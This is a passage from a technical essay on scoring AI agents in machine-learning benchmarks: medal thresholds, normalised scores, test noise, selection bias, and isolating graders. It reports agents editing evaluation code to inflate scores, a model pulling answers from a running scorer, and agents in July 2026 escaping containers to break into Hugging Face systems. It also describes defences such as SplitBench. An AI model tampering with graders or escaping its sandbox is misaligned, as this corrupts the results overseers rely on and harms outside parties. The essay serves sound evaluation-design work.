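| Percentage reduction in error | baseline of 16.8% wrong | 5.4% |
| Position between baseline and ceiling | ceiling at 100% | 5.4% |
| Position between baseline and ceiling | ceiling at 90% | 13.2% |
| Share of the gap to the best human | best entry at 85.2% | 45% |

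### Medals

MLE-bench awards its medals by Kaggle's own thresholds:

| Teams in the contest | Gold | Silver or better | Bronze or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 100 | best 10% | best 20% | best 40% |
| 100 to 249 | best 10 teams | best 20% | best 40% |
| 250 to 999 | best 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | best 50 teams | best 100 teams |
| at least 1,000 | best 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field | best 5% | best 10% |

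In a competition with 1,200 teams, the top 120 teams earn at least a bronze medal and the top 60 at least a silver. The gold cutoff is 10 plus 0.2% of 1,200, or 12.4, so about the top 12 earn gold.

The thresholds are meant to make a medal reflect a similar achievement in every competition, but the share of teams that win one varies a lot. The top 100 teams are the top 40% in a contest of 250 teams, but the top 10% in a contest of 999. In the smaller contest, a bronze medallist may be only slightly better than the median team. The medal rate counts the two bronzes as equal. The one from the larger contest isn't always harder to win, though, because a small contest can attract stronger entrants.

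The medal rate also gives gold and bronze equal weight. o1-preview with AIDE had a medal rate of 16.9%, made up of 9.4% gold, 4.1% silver and 3.4% bronze. More than half of its medals were gold, compared with about one in ten of the medals in a contest with 1,200 teams.

A newer agent shows the same unevenness. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) reports that ML-Master 2.0 won medals on 56.4% of tasks and beat the median human on 63.1%. Only about 7% of its results fell between the median and the bronze cutoff, a range that includes 40% of the teams in a 1,200-team contest. About a third of its submissions were valid but no better than the median.

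The choice of threshold matters more for some agents than for others. If success meant beating the median instead of winning a medal, o1-preview's rate would rise from 16.9% to 29.4%, but ML-Master's would rise by only about an eighth. Agents may cluster at the extremes because, on some tasks, a modern method beats nearly everyone on an old leaderboard.

### Old human leaderboards as a yardstick

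The original contestants' results still set the medal thresholds, but conditions have changed in several ways, some of which help the agent and some of which make its task harder.

In the 2013 contest on whale calls, for example, an agent has half as many labelled recordings as the human contestants but can draw on more than a decade of progress in sound recognition. Human contestants often had weeks or months and feedback from a public leaderboard, whereas the agent has a day and no such feedback. Nobody has measured the net effect of these differences for each competition.

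To account for newer tools, Chan and colleagues rated each competition's complexity for an engineer today. Readers can see from these ratings which contests have become easy, but the medal thresholds stay the same, so a score that won gold in 2013 still counts as gold. Comparing medal rates on old and recent contests would not isolate the effect of newer tools, because models may also have seen more solutions to the older contests.

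Counting medals can make the comparison with people look more exact than it is. Kaggle requires five gold medals for its Grandmaster title, and o1-preview averaged seven across the 75 tasks. But some of those competitions did not award medals, and the agent was not competing against people with the same tools. Only nine people have won medals in more than 75 Kaggle competitions, according to Chan and colleagues. Those people chose which competitions to enter, while an agent has to attempt all 75, so a person's medal count and an agent's medal rate measure different things.

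A new human trial, such as the one in RE-Bench, avoids most of these problems, but readers still need to know how the researchers calculated the human score. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that RE-Bench's 32-hour human result combines four independent eight-hour attempts. One expert who worked on the same solution for 32 hours might do better or worse.

### Percentage improvement

A medal shows where a submission ranks but not how much better it is than what came before. Moukpe and colleagues measure this directly in DeltaML-Bench. If a higher metric is better, the score is

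100 × (agent's result − baseline) / baseline,

and if a lower metric is better, it is

100 × (baseline − agent's result) / baseline.

The largest possible score depends on the published baseline. One task, on detecting industrial defects, has a baseline AUROC of 93.9. AUROC measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, with 50 for guessing and 100 for a perfect ranking. Since the metric can rise by only 6.1 points, a perfect model would score 6.1/93.9, or 6.5%. Another task, on predicting a property of molecules, has a baseline error of 0.065. An agent that reduces the error to 0.052 scores 20%, about three times as much as the perfect defect detector.

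No agent in the study averaged an improvement on either of those tasks, but the same imbalance affects tasks on which agents did improve. A text-summarisation task has a baseline of 27.4 on a metric that goes up to 100, so its maximum score is 265%. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 110% on it in one configuration, more than doubling the published result. A gain that large should prompt a close look at the run, and it also strongly affects the average over 48 tasks.

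The percentage also depends on how the metric is expressed. The image classifier improved by 1.1% if the metric is accuracy but by 5.4% if it is the error rate, although the predictions are identical. If a metric can be negative, the formula can make an improvement look like a loss. In the earlier example from MLE-bench's atom task, where lower is better, halving one of the errors improved the score from −1.15 to −1.50. The second formula gives 0.35 divided by −1.15, which is −30%. Percentages make sense only when a score of zero means there is none of the quantity being measured.

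A few tasks account for most of an agent's average improvement. Moukpe and colleagues report that the five best tasks contribute between 58.0% and 97.8% of an agent's total improvement, depending on the configuration. In six of eight configurations, the median task shows no improvement. GPT-5, with a search-based scaffold called ARG and six hours per run, improved by an average of 10.3% across all tasks, but by only 3.6% across the 43 tasks outside its best five.

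DeltaML-Bench counts any result below the baseline as zero. Suppose an agent's four runs score +4%, +1%, −1% and −4% relative to the baseline. Their average is zero, but this flooring raises it to 1.25%. If a more erratic agent scores +8%, +2%, −2% and −8%, its floored average is 2.5%. Neither agent improves on the baseline on average, but both appear to, and the more erratic one scores twice as high.

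A user who can tell that a solution is worse than the baseline will keep the baseline and lose only the cost of the run, so it is reasonable to floor the score at zero. A floor also keeps one failed training run from ruining an average, since a model with ten times the baseline error would otherwise score −900%. But a user who can't tell will install the worse model, and a floored average hides how often this would happen. A zero in DeltaML-Bench, for example, can mean a slightly worse model, an equal one or a run that produced nothing usable. Publishing the share of runs that fell below the baseline would show how often the model was worse.

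### Position between a baseline and a ceiling

The low maximum score on the defect task comes from dividing by the baseline. Dividing by the room for improvement avoids this. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues convert a task's reward *r* into

max(0, min(1, (*r* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*))),

where *b* is the reward of the starting solution and *c* is the estimated ceiling. The starting solution scores 0% and the ceiling 100%. The "max" turns anything below the baseline into 0, and the "min" turns anything above the ceiling into 1. Because both reference points are in the metric's own units, a switch from dollars to cents changes nothing, and negative metrics cause no trouble.

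The ceiling is hard to choose. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent has to make a graphics library for small devices run with fewer processor instructions. Cole and colleagues set the ceiling at a 6.64-fold reduction, based on a model of an efficient program whose plausible range was 3.7 to 8.3. Suppose an agent cuts the instructions to a third and, for simplicity, that the reward rises linearly with the reduction factor. With the chosen ceiling, the agent scores (3 − 1)/(6.64 − 1), or 35%. It would score 74% with the lowest plausible ceiling and 27% with the highest.

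Moving a task's ceiling rescales every agent's score on that task by the same factor, as long as no agent reaches the ceiling. The agents stay in the same order on that task, but its weight in the overall average changes, which can reverse their overall ranking. Suppose agent A scores 60% on one task and 20% on another, while agent B scores 30% and 44%. A leads on average, 40% to 37%. If the first task's ceiling were twice as far from the baseline, both agents' scores on it would halve, and B would lead, 29.5% to 25%.

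Counting the tasks on which each agent did better is a useful check, because the count barely depends on the ceilings. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra on 16 of OWE-Bench's 26 tasks, so its 10-point lead in the average does not come from one or two generously scaled tasks.

Cole and colleagues set the 26 ceilings in five ways:

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | 6 | solve every chess puzzle |
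| Estimated engineering limit | 6 | approach the fastest speed that the hardware allows |
| Best known result plus a margin | 4 | design concrete buildings 0.37% cheaper than the best known design |
| Model or reference solution | 8 | match a forecast fitted with the correct form of the underlying equations |
| Target set by the task's authors | 2 | reach the full 100 points in aircraft design |

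A score of 100% means something different in each row. For detecting worn bearings in unfamiliar machines, it means an accuracy of 37.5%, set slightly above the best known method's 36%. Guessing would give 12.5%. In chess, it means answering every puzzle correctly, which may be out of reach for the small language model that the agent has to train.

Intermediate scores also differ in meaning across tasks. On five of the tasks with an engineering limit, the reward is logarithmic in the remaining gap between the agent's speed and the limit. Each halving of the gap adds 0.23, and closing 95% of the starting gap gives the full 1. A score of 50% therefore means closing about 78% of the gap. The logarithm gives more credit for the last improvements, which are usually the hardest, but it also means that 50% on these tasks is not equivalent to solving 50% of the chess puzzles.

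The two cut-offs also discard information. The starting aircraft design has a reward of 0.227 and an invalid submission has 0, but both become 0% on the leaderboard, so an agent that breaks a working design scores the same as one that returns it unchanged. A solution far beyond a ceiling also gets no more credit than one that just reaches it. This has rarely mattered for the aircraft so far, because only one of 112 attempts reached the ceiling.

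A well-chosen baseline can remove credit for trivial work. In a task on reconstructing three-dimensional parts from drawings, an agent could submit a copy of the public example of the right kind of part. Cole and colleagues set the baseline at the score such a copy gets, so copying earns 0%.

RE-Bench uses a similar scale, which runs from a starting solution to a reference solution. If someone has built and run the reference solution, its score is achievable, whereas an estimated limit may not be. A better score may still be possible, so 100% means only that the agent matched the score of that particular solution. Zhang and colleagues describe the starting solutions in RE-Bench as weak. A weak start widens the scale, so an agent can earn a good part of the score by making obvious repairs.

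### Share of the gap to the best human

The ceiling can also be a person's result. In MLRC-Bench, the set of seven research competitions, Zhang and colleagues define the score as

100 × (agent − baseline) / (best human − baseline).

This is the OWE-Bench formula with the winning human entry as the ceiling and without the cut-offs, so an agent can score above 100 or below zero. Where the original test set was unavailable, the researchers made a new one and, if they could, reran the winning human solution on it. When they did, the agent and the human were scored on the same test cases, which is a stronger comparison than one with an old leaderboard.

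The best agent in the original study, a version of Google's Gemini with the MLAB scaffold, closed 9.3% of the gap on average. Its seven scores were −0.5, 5.0, −1.1, 0.1, 43.1, 5.6 and 12.9. The 43.1 comes from a rainfall-prediction task, and without it the average would be 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents did well on rainfall because similar solutions are easy to find online. The 12.9 comes from a task about hidden triggers planted in language models, where the baseline was close to random guessing, so there was a lot of room for easy improvement.

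One bad result can have an even larger effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had or tied for the best score on several tasks, but it scored −94.7 on making a model forget part of its training data. This pulled its average down to −5.2, the lowest of the five models compared. If negative scores were floored at zero, as in DeltaML-Bench, Claude would average 9.0 and move from last place to second, just behind Gemini at 9.5.

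The unfloored result is informative for someone who plans to use the agent without checking its work, because it counts the serious damage Claude's method for that task did to the model it was supposed to edit. The floored average is closer to what someone would get if they tested each solution and discarded the bad ones. Each figure is the best of eight attempts.

An agent's score also depends on how far the winning human entry beat the baseline. A one-point gain closes 10% of the gap if that lead was 10 points, but half of it if the lead was two points. With a two-point lead, a loss of two points scores −100, so a competition with a narrow human lead can dominate the average. Luck may also inflate the winning score, because it is the highest of many entries, and this would make every agent look slightly worse.

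Agents have improved a great deal since April 2025, but there is little newer evidence from MLRC-Bench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. A Stanford database lists seven agents for it, the same number as in the original results. The nearest recent comparison is *MLS-Bench* (May 2026), in which agents must invent machine-learning methods that compete with human methods the researchers reproduced. Agents usually failed to match the best human method, even when they were given the full code of strong human solutions. Repeated attempts at improvement narrowed the gap but did not reliably close it.

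*MLS-Bench* also tested how much a comparison with human results depends on equal limits. Its rules limit the size of submitted models. When it removed the size check, agents could raise their scores by making the model bigger, and some oversized submissions beat the best human result. Measured as a share of the gap, those submissions would have scored above 100% without using a better method.

### Test-set noise at the medal line

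All four rules start from a score on a limited number of test cases, so the score depends partly on chance. For a model with true accuracy *p* and a test of *n* independent cases, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an accuracy of 95% and 1,000 cases, this is √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points.

Suppose the bronze line is at 95.3% and the test set has 1,000 cases, so a model needs 953 right for the medal. A model with a true accuracy of 95.0% would get 950 right on average, but it would reach 953 on a little over a third of possible test sets. A model with a true accuracy of 95.6% deserves the medal but would miss it on about three test sets in ten. A difference of 0.3 points can decide whether a model gets a medal, though it would hardly change the score on a continuous scale.

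More runs average out the variation in what the agent does, but they do not reduce the error that comes from having a limited number of test cases. Every run uses the same hidden test set, so if that set happens to favor a certain kind of model, it will do so every time. Only adding test cases reduces this error, and halving it takes four times as many.

When two submissions are scored on the same test, part of the luck cancels out because easy and hard cases affect both. This helps when comparing agents, but much less with most MLE-bench medals, because only the agents are scored on the rebuilt test, which is often smaller than the original. In a 2013 contest on recognising birds by their calls, holding out 20% of the 322 labelled recordings gives a test of about 64. An accuracy of 95% on 64 cases would have a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The kidney-tissue task has only three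 test images, although each contains many structures to find.

The standard error can't fully explain a narrow medal, however. MLE-bench's maintainers list three tasks for their crowded leaderboards: a contest on toxic comments and two practice contests with artificial tabular data. Their test sets are among the benchmark's largest, with roughly 90,000 to 400,000 cases. At 95% accuracy, the standard error would be between 0.03 and 0.07 points, about a tenth or less of the error with 1,000 cases.

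The main problem with these tasks is that the top score is very close to the median, so a medal represents almost no practical difference. Small differences between the test sets used to score humans and agents also become important. The two practice contests use rebuilt test sets, and if the new cases are even slightly easier than Kaggle's, an average submission could win a medal. The toxic-comment task keeps the original test set, so it avoids this mismatch.

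The three tasks make up 4% of the full benchmark, but all three are in the 22-task Lite version, where they can contribute 13.6 percentage points to the medal rate. A developer who reports only Lite results should say how the agent did on these three tasks.

A report can show how much the medal rate depends on narrow results by listing each raw score with its distance from the medal threshold, and by recalculating the rate without the close cases. It can also add a continuous score. In one of their contamination experiments, Chan and colleagues placed each result on a scale from the score of Kaggle's sample submission to the gold-medal score, so a near miss and a narrow win came out almost the same.

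### Matching the rule to the claim

A claim about the artifact itself needs no conversion. Someone who wants to use the image classifier should know that it classified 84.1% of 1,000 test images correctly, with a standard error of about 1.2 points. Also knowing its medal or how far it scored below a ceiling wouldn't help them.

For a method claim, the most useful figure is the difference from the baseline in the metric's own units, reported even when the method does worse. If the metric has a true zero, a percentage can also help readers judge the size of the effect. No formula can show whether the published baseline is fair, so that has to be judged separately.

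Measuring how often an agent succeeds requires a threshold, such as a medal, which evaluators should choose before they see the results. For comparing two agents, a score that places each result between a baseline and a ceiling uses more information, because it also counts improvements that don't cross a threshold. The ranking is more convincing if it stays the same under reasonable changes to the ceilings and the treatment of losses.

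A claim that an agent works at a human level needs human scores for comparison. Medals and the share of the human gap can both support such a claim if the people and the agents had comparable tests, tools and time. An OWE-Bench score can't, because it measures progress towards a mixture of perfect answers, physical limits and estimates. Cole and colleagues warn against reading Claude Fable 5.2's 54.6% as a percentage of human capability.

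## Keeping the grader and the test labels out of the agent's reach

If the raw metric is false, the benchmark's final score is wrong no matter how it is converted. An agent can make the metric false by changing the code that computes it or by obtaining the hidden test labels. Evaluators have to protect both the code and the labels, and protecting one does little to protect the other.

Rescoring an agent's predictions with a clean copy of the grading code can expose a tampered grader, but not leaked test labels. The image classifier, for example, gets 841 of 1,000 test images right. If the agent alters the grading code so that it prints 95%, anyone who rescores the predictions with a clean copy will get 84.1% and notice the discrepancy. If the agent instead copies the hidden labels into its predictions, a clean copy will also give a perfect score, because the predictions match the labels.

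CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts the cheating in its own evaluation logs into similar categories. "Solution contamination" is improper access to a solution during the task, so "contamination" here covers more than exposure in training. "Grader gaming" is exploiting a flaw in the automated scoring. An agent can do this without touching the grading code, for example by submitting something that passes a loosely written test without doing the work.

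### Weak and strong arrangements

The weakest arrangement leaves the grading code in the agent's working folder or lets the agent's own program report its metric. Many ordinary machine-learning projects are set up this way, with one script that trains the model and another that loads the test data and prints the accuracy. Anyone who can edit one can edit the other. That is fine for a developer who wants an honest estimate, but an agent told to raise the number can do so by editing either script. DeltaML-Bench needs its extra checks because the agent can write its own evaluation function.

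In the strong arrangement, the task's author declares in advance which files count as the submission. When the agent stops, the benchmark software freezes those files and copies them to a separate machine, leaving behind everything else the agent installed, changed or still had running. That machine holds a clean copy of the grading code and the hidden answers, and it has no network connection.

This is easiest when the artifact is a file of predictions. MLE-bench's grader only has to read a table, so the agent's code never runs near the labels. To grade a program, the evaluator usually has to run it, which means that code written by the agent is active during the grading. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared how several evaluation frameworks handle this:

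| Framework | Where the agent's code runs during grading | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| METR Task Standard | in the agent's container, with a separate user account for the scoring code | files and programs the agent left there |
| Inspect AI | typically in the agent's sandbox, although the scorer itself runs outside | the same |
| Harbor, shared mode | in the agent's container | the same |
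| SWE-bench | in a fresh container | a test log that the agent's code can write to |
| Harbor, separate mode | in a separate environment | test results from an environment where the agent's code runs |

Using a fresh container, an isolated workspace on a shared computer, removes altered tools and background processes, but the agent's code can still interfere with tests that run alongside it. Hiding the answer file may not be enough either. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR in which a model retrieved the expected answer from the running scoring program.

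According to the documentation for Harbor, the task format that OWE-Bench uses, the separate mode lets authors install the grader's software in advance, which avoids installation failures during grading. But the grader can access only the copied files, so it cannot inspect a result such as a running service.

Scores may still be correct even if the agents could read the labels. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between an answer being within reach, an agent using it, and the score rising as a result. A run can still be valid if the agent never opened the exposed file. Checking this requires a record of what the agent read, so file logs are useful even when the protections seem sound.

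### Testing the two protections separately

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, March 2026) describes an experiment that turned each protection on and off. The three tasks were predicting credit risk from a table, classifying small photographs, and deciding whether a short text is positive or negative. The agents ran on two small open models, TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B-Chat (about 7 billion).

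Each run began in a fresh workspace that contained the data, a training script and an evaluation script. The agent proposed edits to the files, and the benchmark software applied them and ran both scripts. The software recorded which files the training code opened and whether the evaluation script had changed. It also compared the metric reported by the workspace's evaluation script with a trusted metric from reference code.

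There were four protection regimes. The first had no protection. The second locked the evaluator by computing the score with a clean copy of its code outside the workspace, so the agent's edits to its own copy didn't affect the score. The third blocked the training code from opening test files but left the evaluator editable, and the fourth combined both protections.

Atinafu and Cohen tested each regime with prepared attack scripts, with a control that changed nothing, and with two ordinary agents whose instructions were to improve the metric. The ordinary agents' instructions did not mention tampering or the test data. With 120 scripted, 120 control and 240 ordinary runs for each model and regime, the experiment came to 3,840 runs. The results were the same for both models:

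| Regime | Scripted attacks on the evaluator that worked | Scripted reads of test data that worked | Ordinary runs with a compromised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test files blocked | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The scripted attacks succeeded in every run unless both protections were on. With both on, they succeeded in none of the 120 runs per model, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 3% for the success rate. This interval applies only to these scripts and is little evidence of how well the protections would stop new attacks.

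The software did not treat every mismatch between the reported and trusted metrics as tampering, because the two can disagree without it. Without protection, they disagreed in 7 of 120 TinyLlama control runs and 4 of 120 Qwen control runs, although the control had edited nothing. Atinafu and Cohen labelled these cases inconclusive and counted a run as compromised only if there was evidence of an edit or a forbidden read. By that standard, none of the control runs was wrongly counted as compromised.

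The ordinary agents tried to change the evaluator in about half of their runs. An attempt means any edit to the code that computes or reports the metric, so a weak model that rewrites the wrong file by mistake counts the same as one that sets out to inflate its score. In the compromised runs, the reported metric was often well above the trusted one, so many of the edits mattered, but it is not possible to tell from the numbers what led to them.

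The published rate also combines the two ordinary agents, which had equal numbers of runs. Both models would have a rate of one half if one agent always edited the evaluator and the other never did, so the rate doesn't establish that language models generally tamper half the time.

None of the ordinary runs had a recorded attempt to read test data during training, but the recording covered only files opened by the main program and could miss reads by programs it started.

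Locking the evaluator ended the effect on scores, as expected when the agent cannot edit the scoring code. It also increased the ordinary agents' median run time by about 25 to 31%. In the control runs, both protections together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the ordinary agents' more frequent evaluations, each of which triggered more trusted checks. Locking the evaluator might therefore add much less run time in a benchmark that grades only once, after the agent has finished.

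The unprotected runs have another weakness as a measurement, because without the lock the agent could also edit the reference code in the workspace. The trusted metric was therefore least secure in the regimes where tampering could work.

The experiment is good evidence that neither protection can replace the other. It is weak evidence of how often current agents tamper, since both models are far weaker than those at the top of today's leaderboards and the tasks are simple. The protections also applied only to files within the workspace. Atinafu and Cohen did not test whether an agent could break out of its environment, and they recommend stronger enforcement by the operating system.

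### Separating the test from the verdict

The protections in *RewardHackingAgents* do not fully solve the problem of grading a program, because even a clean grader has to run the agent's code. SplitBench, a framework published by Houlamy and colleagues in November 2026, addresses this by separating running a test from judging its result.

In one SplitBench task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that it can return every second character of a text, such as "ace" from "abcdef". An ordinary test contains both the input and the expected answer, so both are present while the agent's code runs. SplitBench sends only the input into a fresh environment and collects the output. A separate program, which the agent's code cannot reach, holds the expected answer and compares it with the output.

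A false report that the tests passed has no effect, even if the agent's code takes complete control of the test environment. The code still has to return the expected value, "ace", and with enough varied tests, the practical way to return the right values is to implement the feature. Each group of tests also runs in its own environment, so nothing left over from one group can affect the next.

Houlamy and colleagues used AI agents to convert 180 of 202 tasks from two coding benchmarks to this design, at a median cost of about $10 per task. They then scored the same files with both the original graders and SplitBench, and the verdicts agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile, and the original grader had used them. In five more, the original grader had counted crashed tests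 as passes. A clean grader therefore corrects for ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate tampering.

Next, they told Claude Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In half of the attempts, it could also read the grading code, though never the expected answers. It finished 307 attempts, and SplitBench rejected 243 of them. None of the 64 passes came from a flaw in the separation. Most came from tests that were too loose, 12 relied on answers that were already public, and three produced the expected outputs without the requested implementation. The last two came from mistakes in the conversion, one of which was a comment in the grading code that stated the answer.

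These results come from the designers' own test, with one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. The instructions ruled out attacks on the container and the network controls, because the model's safeguards would otherwise have stopped the work. SplitBench has therefore not been tested against a determined attempt to escape.

SplitBench cannot grade a task with a speed target, because the agent's code controls the environment where the timing would take place. This matters for machine-learning engineering, where the goal of many tasks is faster code. Graders for those tasks have to accept some risk that the agent's code will distort the timing, or find a way to measure speed from outside. Accuracy is easier to measure from outside, because the evaluator can give a trained model the test inputs, collect its predictions and compare them with labels stored elsewhere.

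### How OWE-Bench, Claw-Eval and LabFactory divide the work

OWE-Bench comes close to the strong arrangement. Its offline verifier scores a frozen copy of the declared files, without the packages that the agent installed. Agents often receive checking tools to use during development, but the verifier uses its own copies of the checking code, so edits to the agent's copies do not affect the grading.

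The chess task also prevents the agent from directly accessing the model it trains. The agent sends training data to a service, which stores each version of the model privately. When the agent chooses a version, the service records digital fingerprints of its files, which would reveal any later substitution. After the agent's environment has shut down, the verifier checks the fingerprints and tests the model on 1,000 private puzzles, without running any of the agent's code.

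Cole and colleagues also tested these defences in the pre-release trials where they asked agents to cheat. They let some of those agents read the verifier's source code. This made the trials more realistic, because a published grader can end up in a later model's training data, and keeping its code secret will not protect it for long. In the leaderboard runs that followed, a few agents tried to tamper with the grader, but none of these attempts raised a score.

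*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the grading scripts and reference answers into the agent's container only after the agent has stopped, so the agent cannot read them while it works. This timing takes the place of a separate machine. The 300 tasks cover general work such as handling email, analysing documents and advising a simulated client.

This protects the answers better than it protects the grading, because the scripts run in a container that the agent could have changed. An altered tool could still affect what they find. Ye and colleagues rely less on the container by keeping other evidence outside it. The software records the agent's actions elsewhere, and the simulated services, such as an email server, log the requests they receive, so an agent can't make a message appear in those logs without sending it.

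*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) evaluates agents that build complete programs for scientific tasks, such as predicting how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. A separate host computer runs the finished program on held-out cases and gives it the inputs without the labels. The host also assigns new case identifiers and reorders the input fields.

Scientific datasets are often public, and the new identifiers stop a program from using a test case's original number to find the answer in a stored copy. But reshuffling does not change the test case itself. A program that contains a DNA sequence and its label, for example, can still recognise the sequence and look up the label.

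### Problems that isolation does not fix

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their separation does not rule out overlap between the test cases and the public data that agents download. For example, their drug-binding program's predictions had a correlation of 0.914 with the measured values on 285 test cases, compared with a reference result of 0.803. But the available records do not confirm that the agent excluded those cases from its training data. The result may therefore overstate how well the program works on new molecules, even though the host computed the correlation correctly and kept its labels private.

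Isolation also does not fix faults in the task. In MLE-bench's pizza competition, the username that gives away the answer is in a file the agent is supposed to read, so moving the grader to another machine would not hide it. Isolation cannot remove a winning solution from a model's memory or correct a badly chosen metric.

Loose tests are a common version of this problem. The attacks on SplitBench showed that the tests for at least 34 of the 180 tasks (19%) accept unsolved work, and the original benchmarks have the same weakness. One task asks the agent to count the tokens in a dataset and write the number to a file, but the test only checks that the correct number appears somewhere in the file, so the fix is to rewrite the test.

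If the grader returns a score for every query, an agent can also learn about the hidden labels by querying it repeatedly, even though the labels never leave the other machine.

Finally, all of these designs depend on barriers that a capable agent may break. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for material related to their tasks. The agents bypassed their network controls through flaws in a software download service they had permission to use. They also exploited a publicly known Linux flaw to act outside a container and take control of the machine running it. Houlamy and colleagues built SplitBench on the same kind of container and warn that an exploit like this would defeat every boundary in their design. They suggest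 small virtual machines, which separate programs more strongly, as a possible replacement.

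## Feedback during the run and the choice of the final submission

An agent that works for a day usually produces many candidate solutions, up to 500 for AIDE, but the evaluator grades only one. The agent chooses among its candidates by comparing their scores, and the winner's score is usually too high. Whether this distorts the benchmark result depends on which data the agent used to choose.

### Why the best-looking score is too high

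Suppose an agent has 100 candidates, each with a true accuracy of 95%, and measures them on 1,000 validation cases. Each measurement has a standard error of 0.7 points, as in the earlier medal example. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 100 scores will on average be 2.51 standard errors, or about 1.8 points, above the true accuracy. The agent picks a candidate that appears to be 96.8% accurate but will get 95% of new cases right.

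This is selection bias. It grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks when their errors are correlated. The table shows by how many points the best score is too high, again with a standard error of 0.7:

| Equally good candidates | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
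| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

An agent's candidates usually have correlated errors, because the agent scores them on the same cases and many are revisions of one another. If the validation set is easy, all the scores rise together, which doesn't affect the choice. Only the error that the candidates don't share can make one look better than another. If the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*, that part has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √(1 − *ρ*), or 0.22 points for a correlation of 0.9. Multiplying by 2.51 gives the 0.6 points in the table. For models with 95% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 means that one candidate is right and the other wrong on only about 10 of the 1,000 cases, compared with 95 if the errors were independent.

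Real candidates also differ in quality, so choosing by score usually helps. Suppose the true accuracies of the 100 candidates also have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring candidate would score about 2.5 points above the average, and about half of that lead would be real. The agent is right to submit it, but it will probably score lower on new data.

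### Choosing on validation data or on the hidden test

When an agent chooses its submission using validation data, the choice inflates the validation score but not the hidden test score. In the example with 100 equal candidates, the winner scores 96.8% on the validation set but averages 95% on the hidden test. If the candidates differ in quality, the agent may pass over a better one, but the hidden score is still an unbiased estimate of the submitted candidate's accuracy.

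If an agent chooses its final submission by its score on the hidden test, the official result includes the luck in that choice. The benchmark would then report 96.8% for a model with a true accuracy of 95%. With the bronze line at 95.3%, as in the earlier example, one such model would win a medal on a little over a third of possible test sets, while the best of 100 with independent errors would win one almost every time.

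Even very coarse feedback can raise an agent's chance of a medal. Suppose an agent has ten candidates, each with an independent 20% chance of earning one. If it submits a candidate at random, it wins a medal 20% of the time. If the grader returns only "medal" or "no medal" for each candidate, and the agent stops at the first medal, the agent's chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

A best-of-several result also uses the hidden test to choose the best attempt. Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview's medal rate rises from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight, counting a medal on any of them. The second figure estimates what repeated attempts could achieve if the agent always picked its best one, but an agent that had to choose without the hidden labels would win fewer medals.

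In OWE-Bench's task on concrete buildings, Cole and colleagues picked one of eight attempts by its hidden score and another by its development score, then tested both on 16 new buildings. The attempt with the best development score earned 0.03 more reward, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The hidden test had only ten buildings, so luck probably explains part of its winner's lead on that test.

Feedback can also reach an agent through its developers. A developer who reruns MLE-bench after every scaffold change and keeps the changes that raise the medal rate is using the hidden tests to choose the scaffold, even if the agent never receives a score during a run. Developers can avoid this by testing changes on MLE-bench's seven spare competitions instead.

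### What happens in a longer search

In many agents, a score also determines what the agent tries next. AIDE takes its highest-scoring working candidate and prompts a language model to improve it, so a lucky score can lead to hours of work on a mediocre solution. To reduce the effect of luck, AIDE uses five-fold cross-validation, which splits the labelled data into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each part has been the test set once, and averages the results.

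Agents can still choose the wrong candidate to submit. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran several search methods on MLE-bench Lite. Submitting the candidate with the best test score from each run, instead of the one with the best validation score, would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. Their best agent won medals in 47.7% of runs. Better selection could gain at most this difference, because a choice based on test scores also benefits from luck in the test set.

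An agent that selects poorly can also lose a medal that an earlier candidate would have won. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o with AIDE 100 hours instead of 24, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%, but it sometimes lost medals during the run. This can happen when the agent switches to a candidate with a better development score but a worse hidden score.

Toledo and colleagues described the difference between validation and test selection as systematic overfitting. Much of the same team later tested that explanation in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They first reproduced the problem with agents that split the data themselves and reported their own scores, and saw performance peak early and then decline. They suspected that evaluation noise was the cause, because each candidate could have a different validation split and some splits were easier than others. In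 some runs, a bug in a candidate's evaluation code produced a perfect validation score, and the search made no further progress. *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with self-reported scores and also uses an external program to score every candidate under identical conditions.

For AIRA2, Hambardzumyan and colleagues divided the labelled data once, before the search. The agent trained on 80%. A separate program scored every candidate on another 10%, whose labels the agent could not see, and returned only the score. The last 10% served only to choose the final submission.

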